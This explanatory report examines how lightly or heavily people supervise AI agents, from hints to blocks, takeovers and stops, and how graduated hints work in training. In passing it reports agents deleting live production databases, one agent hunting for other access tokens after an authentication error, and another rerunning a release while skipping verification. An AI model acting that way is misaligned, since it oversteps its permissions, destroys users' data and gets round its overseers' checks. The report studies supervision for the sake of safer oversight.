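# Light and heavy human intervention in supervising AI agents: hints, blocks and escalation rules

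## What it means to intervene lightly or heavily

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, and a robot arm looks, moves and looks again. Most agents have a supervisor, which may be a person or an automated checker acting for one. An intervention is anything the supervisor does that changes what the agent does next, such as making a passing remark, blocking a command or ending the session. Heavy interventions prevent more immediate damage, but they use the supervisor's time and take decisions away from an agent that may need the practice.

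The trade-off now concerns ordinary programmers as well as researchers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default since 14 August 2026. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

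### The agent's loop, and learning from it

All these agents run the same loop. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the result of the action becomes part of the next observation. For a coding agent built on a language model, the observation is text containing the user's request, the steps so far, and the output of the last command. The action is usually a tool call, a request to the surrounding software to run a command or open a file. Most of the interventions below take place between this request and its execution.

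Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), a review of ways to help such learners, describes the process as follows. In state sₜ the agent takes action aₜ, and the environment returns a new state sₜ₊₁ and a reward rₜ₊₁, a number that scores the outcome. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. The agent has no evidence about actions it never tries, so it must sometimes explore, which means taking an action other than the one it currently rates best. Many learners also estimate value, the total reward to expect from a given point on, which is written V(s) for a state and Q(s, a) for an action taken in that state. In current agents the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes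 its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

An agent can learn from its own actions or from someone else's. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain the difference with a robot that keeps missing a grasp. In behaviour cloning, a person steers the arm, and the robot's policy, a neural network, is trained to reproduce the person's movement in each recorded situation. If the gripper drifts slightly off the object into a position that no recording covers, the policy may have no good action there, and small errors grow. Interactive methods therefore let the robot act and ask an expert for the right action in whatever situation it reaches. Often a person takes over the controls after a mistake, and the recording of the correction becomes new training data. Off-policy methods can also learn from stored experience from any source,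 including earlier versions of the policy. An intervention during training therefore affects both what happens now and what data the agent can learn from later.

### A ladder of interventions

In April 2026 a coding agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live database and newer backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the test environment. The deletion took one call to the cloud provider and nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later.

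In a simpler case, a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing migration, a scripted change to the structure of a database, in the test environment. The agent proposes a command that deletes and rebuilds every table. That would be reasonable on a test copy, but the address in the agent's configuration is for the live database, which holds customer records. The supervisor sees the command before it runs and has eight options.

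| Option | What the supervisor does | What the agent can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Reads the command and lets it run | Everything |
| Question | Asks which database the address leads to | Everything, including whether to look |
| General hint | Advises checking the environment before deleting data | What to check, and what to do about it |
| Specific correction | Points out that this is the live database and gives the test address | Whether to comply |
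| Block with a reason | Refuses the command and explains that it would destroy live data | Any other action, with a clue to which are acceptable |
| Block without a reason | Refuses the command | Any other action, without the clue |
| Takeover | Runs the migration on the test database, then hands the work back | Nothing until the handover |
| Stop | Ends the session | Nothing |

Watching is not strictly an intervention, since the agent does what it would have done anyway, but every other option depends on it. The question, the general hint and the specific correction are all hints, because they make a good action more likely but leave the choice to the agent. Bignold and colleagues make the same distinction between advice, which a learner may decide not to follow, and methods that force an action on it. Because the agent still chooses, a hint may not prevent a mistake. An agent asked which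 database it is about to delete can answer "the test one" and carry on. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, so a question at the right moment might have saved the database, although a language model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

The order of the ladder is only approximate. A specific correction nearly tells the agent what to do next, while a block rules out one command and leaves many others available. The correction still ranks lower because the agent can ignore it. The two kinds of block forbid the same thing, but an agent may mistake a refusal without a reason for a technical fault. Two incidents in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggest what the agent might do then, though neither began with a supervisor's refusal. One agent hit an authentication error and started searching for other access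 tokens. Another saw a check fail before a software release and tried again with an option that skips verification. When the automated checker in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block.

Heavy interventions come in more grades than the table shows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build in a graded series, from slowing an agent down and pausing it, through isolating it, to full termination, along with a way to redirect it without ending the whole workflow. It also makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. That duty matters in the example because ending the session one second after the tables are gone stops the agent but doesn't restore them.

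Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by the mental effort they demand of the supervisor. Pausing a process or rejecting its result demands the least. Taking over the controls demands more, and changing data, thresholds or rules for the case at hand demands more still. The most demanding interventions involve several processes whose effects on one another the supervisor has to foresee. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on users. If it is roughly right, some of the strongest interventions are also the least demanding. Anyone can refuse a command that looks alarming, but to write a specific correction, the supervisor must know, for example, which database the agent should have used.

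### Strength, frequency and timing

Intensity, the overall heaviness of supervision, has three parts. Strength is how much a single intervention determines the agent's next step. Frequency is how often the supervisor intervenes. Timing is whether the supervisor intervenes early or late in the task, and before or after harm occurs.

Suppose the migration takes two hours. One programmer sends fifty short corrections, such as a better table name, a different order of steps, or a missing index. No single correction is strong, but by the end few of the decisions are the agent's own. Another programmer stays silent until the last command, then takes over. Taking over is the strongest intervention short of stopping the agent, but by then the agent has made almost every decision itself and seen how each turned out. Calling either programmer the heavier supervisor would hide this difference, which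 is the one that matters for learning.

Experienced users of a coding agent approve fewer actions in advance than new users do, but they interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from an Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let about 20 percent of sessions run with every action approved automatically, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Over the same span, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

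How often a person has to intervene also depends on how long each intervention stays in force. Bignold and colleagues distinguish advice that the learner uses once and discards from advice that it stores. In the work they reviewed in 2021, trainers who could give a general rule instead of advice for one state at a time had to give much less guidance, and the learners did better. Block rules in today's coding agents work the same way. A programmer writes "never delete tables outside the test environment" into the settings once, and the rule may block a hundred commands.

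*Q-OIL* (2026) examined records of real human takeovers and found that people took over after the value of the agent's situation had levelled off or fallen. It measured this progress over the preceding k steps as V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ). It also compared the value Q of the action the agent was about to take with the value of the best action available, and the ratio was nearly identical whether or not a person intervened. The last action before a takeover therefore need not be the one at fault.

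A supervisor who waits for a visible decline cannot stop a command that destroys everything at once, and such a command may not look dangerous. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a developer's Reddit account of an incident in July 2026, after he gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to his website's database. The agent ran a command in the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command uses a "shadow" database, which Prisma empties first, and the agent had entered the live one. The reset affected all 22 tables, although backups and other sources held most of the data. A reviewer scanning the command for words like "delete" or "drop" would have found none. Letting a harmful action through like this is called a miss, and stopping an acceptable action is called a false alarm.

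### Two aims

Supervisors intervene to prevent immediate harm and to make the agent need less supervision later. A block with a reason can do both. For example, blocking a database migration and telling the agent that the address it is using leads to the live database protects that database and lets the agent finish the migration on the right copy without further help.

Preventing damage conflicts with letting the agent learn when a mistake would be instructive and its damage bearable. For example, an agent in training might work on a test database shared by ten colleagues, who each lose an afternoon whenever it wipes the tables. A supervisor who blocks every such command prevents this, but the policy never receives the low reward that follows a deletion, and an agent that relies on the block has no reason to start checking database addresses itself. How much learning is lost depends on the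 training method. Whether to accept that loss depends largely on whether the damage is reversible, and when it isn't, prevention must take priority. Luo and colleagues point out that a digital system can often be restored from a saved copy, while rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object it broke.

Herrmann treats a recurring intervention as a practical sign that the second aim is not being met. His example is the automatic brake assistant in trucks, which can trigger needlessly when cars pull in from a slip road. Pressing an override button solves the problem only that one time, so if drivers press it at every slip road, somebody should change the assistant.

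### Three senses in which an agent learns

"The agent learned from the correction" can mean three things. The first is that its weights change. This happens in training, when the network updates on data that includes the block, the takeover or the resulting reward, and the change carries over to later tasks.

In the second sense, only the context changes, meaning the text the model reads before it picks its next action. If a coding agent's command is refused with a reason, the agent can act on that refusal for the rest of the session because it stays in the context. The model's weights don't change, so a new session starts without the lesson unless someone or something has saved it. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat adaptation within a single attempt as background and use "retained change" only for what affects later attempts or later learning.

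In the third sense, people do the learning and then change the agent's notes, its rules, the checker that monitors it, or the data for its next round of training. Anthropic tested the automated checker on 52 real cases of overreach by its coding agent, collected from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Herrmann describes a similar process, in which a system records interventions as examples for retraining and a human expert approves the change before it takes effect.

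The worry that an agent cannot learn from mistakes it never makes belongs to the first sense, and most directly to reinforcement learning from the agent's own trials. It applies less simply to imitation, where the agent learns from the supervisor's takeover but misses the situations that an early takeover kept it from reaching. It hardly applies to a deployed agent with fixed weights, because even wiping the live database would not change those weights.

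During a session, an intervention can deprive a deployed agent of information. If the supervisor refuses an action without giving a reason, the agent doesn't learn why. If the supervisor takes over in a separate window, the agent resumes with an outdated picture of the database, and a stop discards the whole context. In the third sense, the lesson is lost when nobody records the intervention. Even a careful record is incomplete because a blocked command has no outcome, so a reviewer has to judge from the command alone whether the block was a false alarm. The senses can also interact. If a company later trains on logged sessions, a refusal that began as a line of context may affect the weights of the next model.

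## Hints of increasing strength and how much help still teaches

In the migration example, the question, the general advice and the specific correction all address the same mistake, and each leaves the agent less to work out than the one before. A series like this is called a graduated hint. The supervisor starts with the weakest hint and moves to a stronger one only if the agent still fails.

Teachers call this idea scaffolding. The usual reference is *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, a 1976 article by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross. In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe it as temporary support that responds to the individual learner, lets the learner do tasks they couldn't do alone, and ends as competence develops. The support has to fit what the learner currently lacks, and the teacher has to remove it later, which is called fading.

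Most of the evidence below on whether this works for AI agents comes from reinforcement learning of language models, where researchers can add hints to thousands of training tasks and then test the model without hints.

### Why help can be too weak or too strong

A common training method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

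Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

Here Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, R̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. A positive Aᵢ makes the model more likely to produce that attempt again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one attempt in eight passes, its Aᵢ is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if a human reader would find the failures instructive.

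So a task teaches only when its attempts have mixed results. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how often that happens for a model reading a hint. If each attempt passes with probability p, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all pass with probability p^G. What remains is the probability of a mixed group:

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

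For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt passes, p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group is mixed, u(p) | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

At a success rate of p = 0.01, only about one group in 13 is useful for training. A hint that raises p to 0.5 makes nearly every group useful. A hint that raises it to 0.99 brings the share back down to about one in 13, although the model now looks almost perfect. Hint writers have a wide margin, because at any success rate between 20 and 80 percent, at least 83 percent of groups contain both successes and failures.

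The average success rate can look ideal even when few groups are mixed. Suppose half the groups get a useless hint that leaves p at 0.01, and the other half get a hint that nearly gives away the answer and raises p to 0.99. The average success rate is then 50 percent, but only 8 percent of groups are mixed. Liao and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given average success rate, variation between hints can only reduce the share of mixed groups.

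Zhang, Hu and colleagues extend the argument to one hint shared by a whole class of tasks. If the hint raises the class's success rate from s to σ, the average spread of rewards within groups grows only when σ lies between s and 1 − s. Help that raises a class from 20 percent to as high as 80 percent can therefore increase the spread, but any help reduces it for a class already at 50 percent. The result assumes that the hint lifts every task in the class equally, which real hints won't do.

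The formula for u(p) assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that the reward is either 0 or 1. With partial credit the idea still holds approximately, since the model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. A more serious limit is that u(p) measures only how often the model learns something while reading the hint. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that their analysis does not model how much of that learning carries over to work without the hint. The analysis alone would favour leaving a useful hint on all the time, which worked badly when they tried it.

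### Finding the weakest hint that works

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a training method built around graduated hints. Before training, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, used each maths problem and its worked solution to write three tiers of hints. For a problem about the longest side of a right-angled triangle, the knowledge tier would name Pythagoras's theorem, the planning tier would suggest putting the two known sides into it, and the solution tier would begin the arithmetic. Each tier has four items, which the student model receives cumulatively.

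1. For the first 15 percent of training, the student gets no hints. Many early failures come from things like an unfamiliar answer format, and practice alone fixes them.
2. After that, the student makes eight attempts at each problem. If any of them passes, ordinary GRPO continues and the hints stay out of it.
3. If all eight fail, the program tries the hints from the most abstract to the most concrete, with one new attempt at each of the twelve levels, and stops at the first success.
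4. The successful attempt replaces one of the eight failures, so the group is mixed and the student can learn from it. If even the strongest hint fails, the problem teaches nothing this time.

The program needed hints for only 17.4 percent of samples with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with about 7 billion weights. When tested without hints on seven sets of maths problems, the model averaged 50.9 percent, compared with 45.2 percent after plain GRPO on the same data. Four other small models gained between 2.7 and 3.9 points. The 44 percent relative improvement on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination represents only four more correct answers, from 9 to 13 out of 30.

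In SAGE, the method of Liao and colleagues, the student writes its own hints during training, without a stronger model. It reads the reference solution and writes hints at three levels, under instructions never to reveal the final answer. One example problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The weakest hint is to rewrite both numerals as expressions in b. The medium hint states that b + 7 must divide 9b + 7 and suggests combining the two so that b cancels. The strongest hint includes the first conversion and shows what to subtract. The student then has to list the divisors of a constant, keep those that give a base above 9, and add up the results.

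Like Scaf-GRPO, SAGE gives the student a hint only after a whole group of attempts fails, and a stronger one only if the last did not help. But SAGE runs a full new group with each hint, so all the attempts it compares had the same help, whereas Scaf-GRPO compares one attempt that had a hint with seven that did not. SAGE also has the student rewrite the hints during training, so they change with the student's ability.

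With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the weakest of three students, SAGE reduced the share of training problems that never produced a correct attempt from 40.2 to 30.0 percent. The model averaged 23.9 percent on six maths tests without hints, against 21.9 percent with plain GRPO. The two stronger students improved by 1.2 and 1.3 points. The gains were modest for 2.3 times the training time. A faster version, which raises a problem's hint level if fewer than 35 percent of attempts passed on the previous run through the data, took 1.2 times as long and scored between 0.4 and 1.1 points lower than the full method.

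Liao and colleagues also reran Scaf-GRPO on their own 15,000 problems, with hints from GPT-5.2. It scored within 0.4 points of plain GRPO on all three students but did not beat it on any of them. The choice of problems may partly explain this. Liao and colleagues did not filter theirs by difficulty, while Zhang, Wu and colleagues had filtered theirs to suit each student. Without that filter, their 7-billion-weight model averaged 46.2 percent instead of 50.9. Graduated hints seem to help most when training contains plenty of problems just out of the student's reach.

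### Testing hints and taking them away

Both methods start from a worked solution to each problem. But an agent doing household chores or searching the web more often lacks a habit that is useful across many tasks, such as checking which appliance can heat food. AutoScaffold uses a second model, GPT-5.5, as a teacher to identify what the agent lacks. The teacher's weights do not change.

Every ten training steps, the teacher compares the student's success rates with and without hints, reads transcripts of attempts, and reviews its last three decisions. It then writes or edits strategies for whole classes of tasks. In maths, it also sets how much of the reference solution each problem shows. Before a new strategy is used, the student tries a set of reserved tasks with no class hint, with the current hint, and with the proposed hint. The teacher then uses the three success rates to decide which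 version to keep, if any. At most half of a class's groups receive the strategy, so the student keeps practising without it.

For example, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the student could heat an object and put it away in only 6.2 percent of unaided attempts. In four failed transcripts, the teacher found 38 actions involving the coffee machine or the stove and none involving the microwave, the only appliance in the game that heats food. It wrote a new hint naming the microwave and telling the student to put the heated object down once. On 30 reserved games, the success rate was 6.7 percent without a hint, 30 percent with the old hint and 40 percent with the new one, so the teacher adopted the new hint. The teacher also wrote an equally sensible-looking procedure for tasks with two objects, but dropped it because the student scored 10.0 percent with it and 13.3 percent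 without it. That difference is one game in 30, so these tests are noisy.

By the next update, unaided success on heating tasks had risen to 16.7 percent. Success on cleaning tasks rose more, from 21.6 to 47.4 percent, although the teacher had not changed the cleaning hint, so part of the progress came from ordinary training. The teacher withdrew the heating hint four updates later, when it no longer helped.

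Fading did not always reduce help steadily. In one maths run, the average share of the reference solution revealed to the student rose from 28.7 to 33.7 percent over the first 100 steps, then fell to 26.7 percent by the end. The teacher was revealing more of the solution for problems the student kept failing and less for those it had learned to solve.

The table gives scores from all three methods, with every student working without hints at the test.

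| Method | Student model | Test | Training without hints (%) | Training with hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Seven maths sets | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| SAGE | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Six maths sets | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| SAGE | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Six maths sets | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| AutoScaffold | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Six maths sets | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| AutoScaffold | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | ALFWorld household tasks | 86.7 | 93.9 |
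| AutoScaffold | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Questions answered by searching | 42.1 | 46.1 |

AutoScaffold's scores are averages over three runs, but the scores it is compared with come from earlier papers. In maths it only matches SAGE. The larger gains are on tasks with many steps, which are closer to what agents do. All the student models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether much larger models would gain as much.

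Zhang, Hu and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time and retrained the ALFWorld student. When the teacher used its hints without testing them, the student's score fell from 93.9 to 79.8 percent, well below the 86.7 percent it reached when trained without hints. A fixed set of hints did even worse, at 78.6 percent. That set came from another method, Skill0, and was not written for this student, so the low score could reflect a poor fit from the start, a failure to keep up with the student's progress, or both.

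A further experiment tested the second fault more directly. At several points in training, the researchers made three copies of the student and trained each for 20 more steps, one with the teacher's newly revised hints, one with the previous hints and one with none. The copy with the revised hints did best every time, which suggests that out-of-date hints did hold the student back, even when the same teacher had written them.

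### Is the weakest sufficient hint always best?

Scaf-GRPO is based on the view that the best hint is the weakest one that produces a success, because it leaves the most work to the student. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested this by skipping the abstract tiers and giving solution hints immediately, the average score fell from 50.9 to 48.4 percent. When they instead kept the tiers but gave each one all at once rather than item by item, it fell to 47.7 percent. Both results favour weak hints, but most of the first gap comes from three small competition sets, where one or two more right or wrong answers noticeably change the average.

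SAGE's results give the view less support. Liao and colleagues took about 4,500 problems that the student had never solved during ordinary training and kept the hints at one level throughout. The average test score was 54.1 percent without hints and 56.7, 56.4 and 57.1 percent with weak, medium and strong hints. In this range, having a hint mattered more than its strength. One possible reason is that weak and strong hints can both leave a group with mixed results, where the u(p) curve is flat. In a separate comparison, raising the hint level only when needed scored 59.2 percent, against 58.3 for a constant medium hint.

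Even the strongest SAGE hint withholds the final answer. If a hint gives the answer away, every attempt in a group can pass, and the model then learns nothing from the group. If most attempts copy the answer correctly and a few fail, the mixed results provide a training signal, but it rewards copying, because a pass/fail checker passes copied and reasoned answers alike. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, training three student models to imitate full worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 left all of them worse at maths than before, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct falling from 65.8 to 41.5 percent. Imitation differs from reading a hint in more than the amount of help given, though, and the students may have done worse because DeepSeek-R1's style did not suit them.

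Very strong hints can still be worth keeping in reserve. The last level of Scaf-GRPO's solution tier is nearly a complete worked solution, yet removing that tier lowered the average to 48.0 percent. If the student fails a problem with every weaker hint, the alternative to giving it a nearly complete solution is another group of eight failed attempts.

A separate danger is that the student can come to depend on even well-chosen hints. When a hinted attempt succeeds, these methods make the student more likely to repeat that attempt when given both the problem and the hint. Any improvement on the problem alone is a side effect of using the same weights in both cases. Scaf-GRPO and SAGE both tried the more direct route of training the student as if it had found the hinted solution unaided, but Scaf-GRPO's average fell to 47.3 percent and SAGE's to 56.5 percent. This is probably because the unaided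 student is very unlikely to produce such a solution, which makes the updates unstable.

Practice without help is therefore essential. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put the class hint into every group, the ALFWorld student scored 86.0 percent, slightly worse than with no hints, although the same teacher wrote the hints in the same way. In Scaf-GRPO and SAGE, students get this practice automatically because they first try every problem without a hint. Scaf-GRPO students given hints from the start did less well, averaging 46.2 percent. This result covers only part of the wider question of when to offer help, which education researchers call the assistance dilemma.

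### When a person gives the hints

No person gave hints in any of these experiments. Older research did study human trainers, but with simpler agents. It distinguishes evaluative advice, a judgement on what the agent has just done, from informative advice, a recommendation about what to do next.

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of advice, given by 20 students with no experience of machine learning. The agent was learning Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Ten participants approved or disapproved of the agent's last action, adding 1 to its reward or subtracting 1. The other ten recommended accelerating left or right. All 20 had learned the best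 strategy beforehand and had half a second per step to respond.

The recommendations were about twice as accurate as the judgements. Participants who gave recommendations also advised the agent on more than twice as many steps as those who gave judgements. Their rate of advice per opportunity was nearly double, but that difference could easily be due to chance because there were so few participants (p = 0.11). It counted as significant only because the study used an unusually loose threshold.

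Delay probably explains much of the gap in accuracy. In Mountain Car, the right direction usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a recommendation that arrives a moment late is still correct. A late "no" is applied to a different action, which may have been a good one. The participants also leaned towards approval, with 66 percent of their judgements positive on average. Recommendations hardly carried more information than judgements here, because participants had only two directions to choose from. They can carry more when there are more options, since picking one of eight actions conveys three bits and a yes or no conveys one.

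The study is more informative about people than about how well agents learn, which Bignold and colleagues did not set out to measure. They point to earlier work by Griffith and colleagues, in which agents with simulated advisers mostly learned more from recommendations than from evaluations. The agent in the Mountain Car study also had to carry out every recommendation, so in this report's terms each one was a takeover lasting a single step. The training methods of 2025 and 2026 combine the two kinds of advice, with the checker evaluating every attempt and the hint informing some of them. Delay matters less for a coding agent that waits for an answer, since the supervisor can name the command in question.

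Other parts of the training results carry over less easily to deployed agents. A deployed agent usually has one attempt at a task instead of eight, so u(p) doesn't apply to it. Failed attempts in training use up only computing time, while one failed migration can destroy a company's customer records. The hint writers in Scaf-GRPO and SAGE had a correct solution in front of them, and a programmer who already had one might not need the agent. And because the agent's weights stay fixed in deployment, leaving it more of the work does not build a lasting skill.

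The strongest practical lesson is that the written instructions an agent reads at the start of every session are worth testing. These are standing hints, much like AutoScaffold's class strategies, and teams often write them after seeing one or two failures. A team could run a few typical tasks with and without a new instruction before adopting it, and repeat the comparison when a new model replaces the old one. AutoScaffold's large loss from untested hints came through training, so the harm to a deployed agent might be smaller. But the two-object procedure looked sensible and may have made things slightly worse, which is a reason not to judge such instructions by how they read. If the team also plans to train on its session logs, it should leave the instruction out of some sessions so that the next model gets practice working unaided.

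Within a session, the drawback of starting with a weak hint is the extra time it takes. Suppose each exchange with the agent takes five minutes, a general hint solves the problem 60 percent of the time, and a specific correction always does. Starting with the general hint takes seven minutes on average, and going straight to the correction takes five. For a one-off task, the extra two minutes bring little benefit, and the supervisor may as well state the live address and give the right one. The general hint is worth the extra time if the agent faces more decisions of the same kind in that session, because it covers those as well. It is also better when the supervisor is unsure of the answer and the agent can find out.

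That calculation assumes that no harm follows if the general hint fails. If the agent tries to run a deletion command on the live database, the supervisor should block the command first and then choose the hint. How firmly to restrain the agent and how much to tell it are separate decisions, and once the command is blocked, the supervisor has time to begin with a question.

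## Helping too early: evidence from tutors and trainees

Scaf-GRPO and SAGE give hints only after a whole group of attempts has failed. A supervisor watching one agent work on one task has no such group to wait for and has to judge partway through whether the agent is about to go wrong. The earlier the supervisor judges, the less evidence there is. The timing of a hint is therefore a separate question from its strength. The hint "this is the live database" is equally strong whether the agent reads it before opening its first file or just before running a command, but giving it at the start prevents anyone from finding out whether the agent would have checked the address itself.

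Researchers have studied this question in human learners for decades, and more recently with language models as both teacher and student.

### The assistance dilemma and the guidance hypothesis

In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven asked how a teaching program should balance giving help against withholding it, and called this the assistance dilemma. They were reviewing experiments with Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow a student's work on a problem and offer hints. Help saves time and gets students unstuck, but withholding it makes them work out the answer themselves, which can help them remember it if they succeed. They regarded the right balance as an open problem.

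Later experiments found some benefit from a middle level of help. In three studies, students who alternated worked examples with computer-tutored problems learned no more than students who only solved tutored problems, but they learned more efficiently. A later comparison also found that worked examples were the quickest and least tiring material, but found no sign that they suited weaker students better than stronger ones. So a lot of help doesn't always reduce learning, and the common advice to give beginners more help is less certain than it sounds.

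Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in 1984 after reviewing experiments in which people practised a movement and were told how far off they had been. Frequent feedback improved their performance during practice but could make it worse on a later test without feedback. The hypothesis is that learners use the feedback to correct their next attempt and never learn to sense their own errors. Most of the early experiments used very simple movements, but with harder skills, such as slalom movements on a ski simulator, frequent feedback sometimes improved later performance too, perhaps because beginners at a hard task can't yet detect their own errors.

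Both lines of research suggest judging help by how the learner does once it is gone.

### When language models act as teachers

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces INT-BENCH, a test of when language models choose to help, played as a game between two models.

1. The student solves a problem alone and writes out its reasoning, and a judge marks the answer.
2. The teacher reads the recorded reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece it either waits or steps in with a message, which it can do only once.
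3. If the teacher steps in, the program cuts the reasoning at that point and inserts the message, and the student continues from there to a new answer.

The student has already finished once, so the researchers know how it would have done without help. A supervisor normally never finds this out. In a second version of the game, the teacher sees the whole attempt and whether the answer was right before deciding whether and where to step in.

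The 1,500 problems were split equally among code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 43 percent of them alone, with success rates ranging from 70.4 percent in mathematics to 14.4 percent on brain teasers. The four teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and each went through all the problems three times.

When the teachers didn't know the outcome, they stepped in on 90 percent of problems, on average 18 percent of the way through. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98 percent of the problems that the student would have solved anyway, and GPT-OSS-120B on all of them. The teachers tended to step in after the first piece of text, whatever its size. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary changed little. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which in maths stepped in on 37 percent of problems, and on only 13 percent of those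 the student would have solved.

Teachers who knew the outcome stepped in on 54 percent of problems, on average 56 percent of the way through. They left the student alone on more than 97 percent of the problems it had solved.

When teachers intervened without knowing the outcome, 25.5 percent of their interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4 percent did the reverse, a net gain of 20 percentage points. When they knew the outcome, the net gain was 30 points and only 1.2 percent of interventions did harm. The 5.4 percent is low partly because it is a share of all interventions, including those on problems the student would have got wrong anyway. The rates for each teacher and subject imply that about 38 percent of interventions fell on problems the student would have solved, so roughly one in seven of those right answers became wrong. Some of these changes may be due to chance,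 because the student's output varies from run to run and no version of the game had the student resume from the same point without a message.

Knowing the outcome made each intervention more useful, but it probably didn't raise the total number of problems solved. Over all 18,000 rounds in each version, help from the uninformed teachers added about 18 points to the student's accuracy, and help from the informed teachers added about 16. These figures are rough because Teo and colleagues had to leave out 23 percent of the informed interventions, mostly ones where they couldn't locate the point the teacher had chosen. The informed teachers intervened about 40 percent less often. If the number of messages doesn't matter, helping too readily does little harm to the average result on the current task. Any argument against it has to be about the supervisor's time or what the student learns.

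To measure learning, the researchers gave the student 300 new problems that required the same skills as earlier ones. When the student could read the record of its helped attempt at the earlier problem, its score changed by −2 points in maths, −4 in code and +4 in brain teasers, compared with having no record. None of these changes was a reliable gain. Teo and colleagues suspect that the messages were too specific to the original problem. But the record of the student's unaided attempt did no better, at −1, −3 and +3 points, so the experiment doesn't show that early help kept the student from learning something it would have learned by struggling alone. The student's weights never changed, so it could learn only from the text in its context.

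### How people helped the same student

The researchers also asked 50 people to teach the same student on 30 of the brain teasers. Only half of these people knew the outcome before deciding. The table compares the people with the models on those teasers.

| Measure (%) | People, outcome unknown | Models, outcome unknown | People, outcome known | Models, outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an intervention | 74 | 94 | 79 | 71 |
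| Average point of intervention, as a share of the student's reasoning | 74 | 24 | 63 | 57 |
| Rounds with an intervention, where the student would have succeeded | 37 | 72 | 40 | 0 |
| Interventions that revealed the full solution | 5 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

One puzzle changes BEETROOT into YOURSELF a letter or two at a time, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 stepped in when the student had only begun writing its first sentence, and explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". One participant let the student describe the whole sequence of letter changes, then told it to say the phrase out loud.

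Knowing the outcome hardly changed what people did. They still stepped in on 40 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded, sometimes to praise the student and sometimes to point out a faulty step that didn't affect the outcome. A supervisor who looks only at outcomes would miss that step, and it might matter on the next problem.

These people did not necessarily teach well. More than half had no teaching experience, and having to type each message may have made them more willing to wait. Teo and colleagues compared when people and models stepped in and what they wrote, but not how much the student gained from each.

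### Advising on a budget

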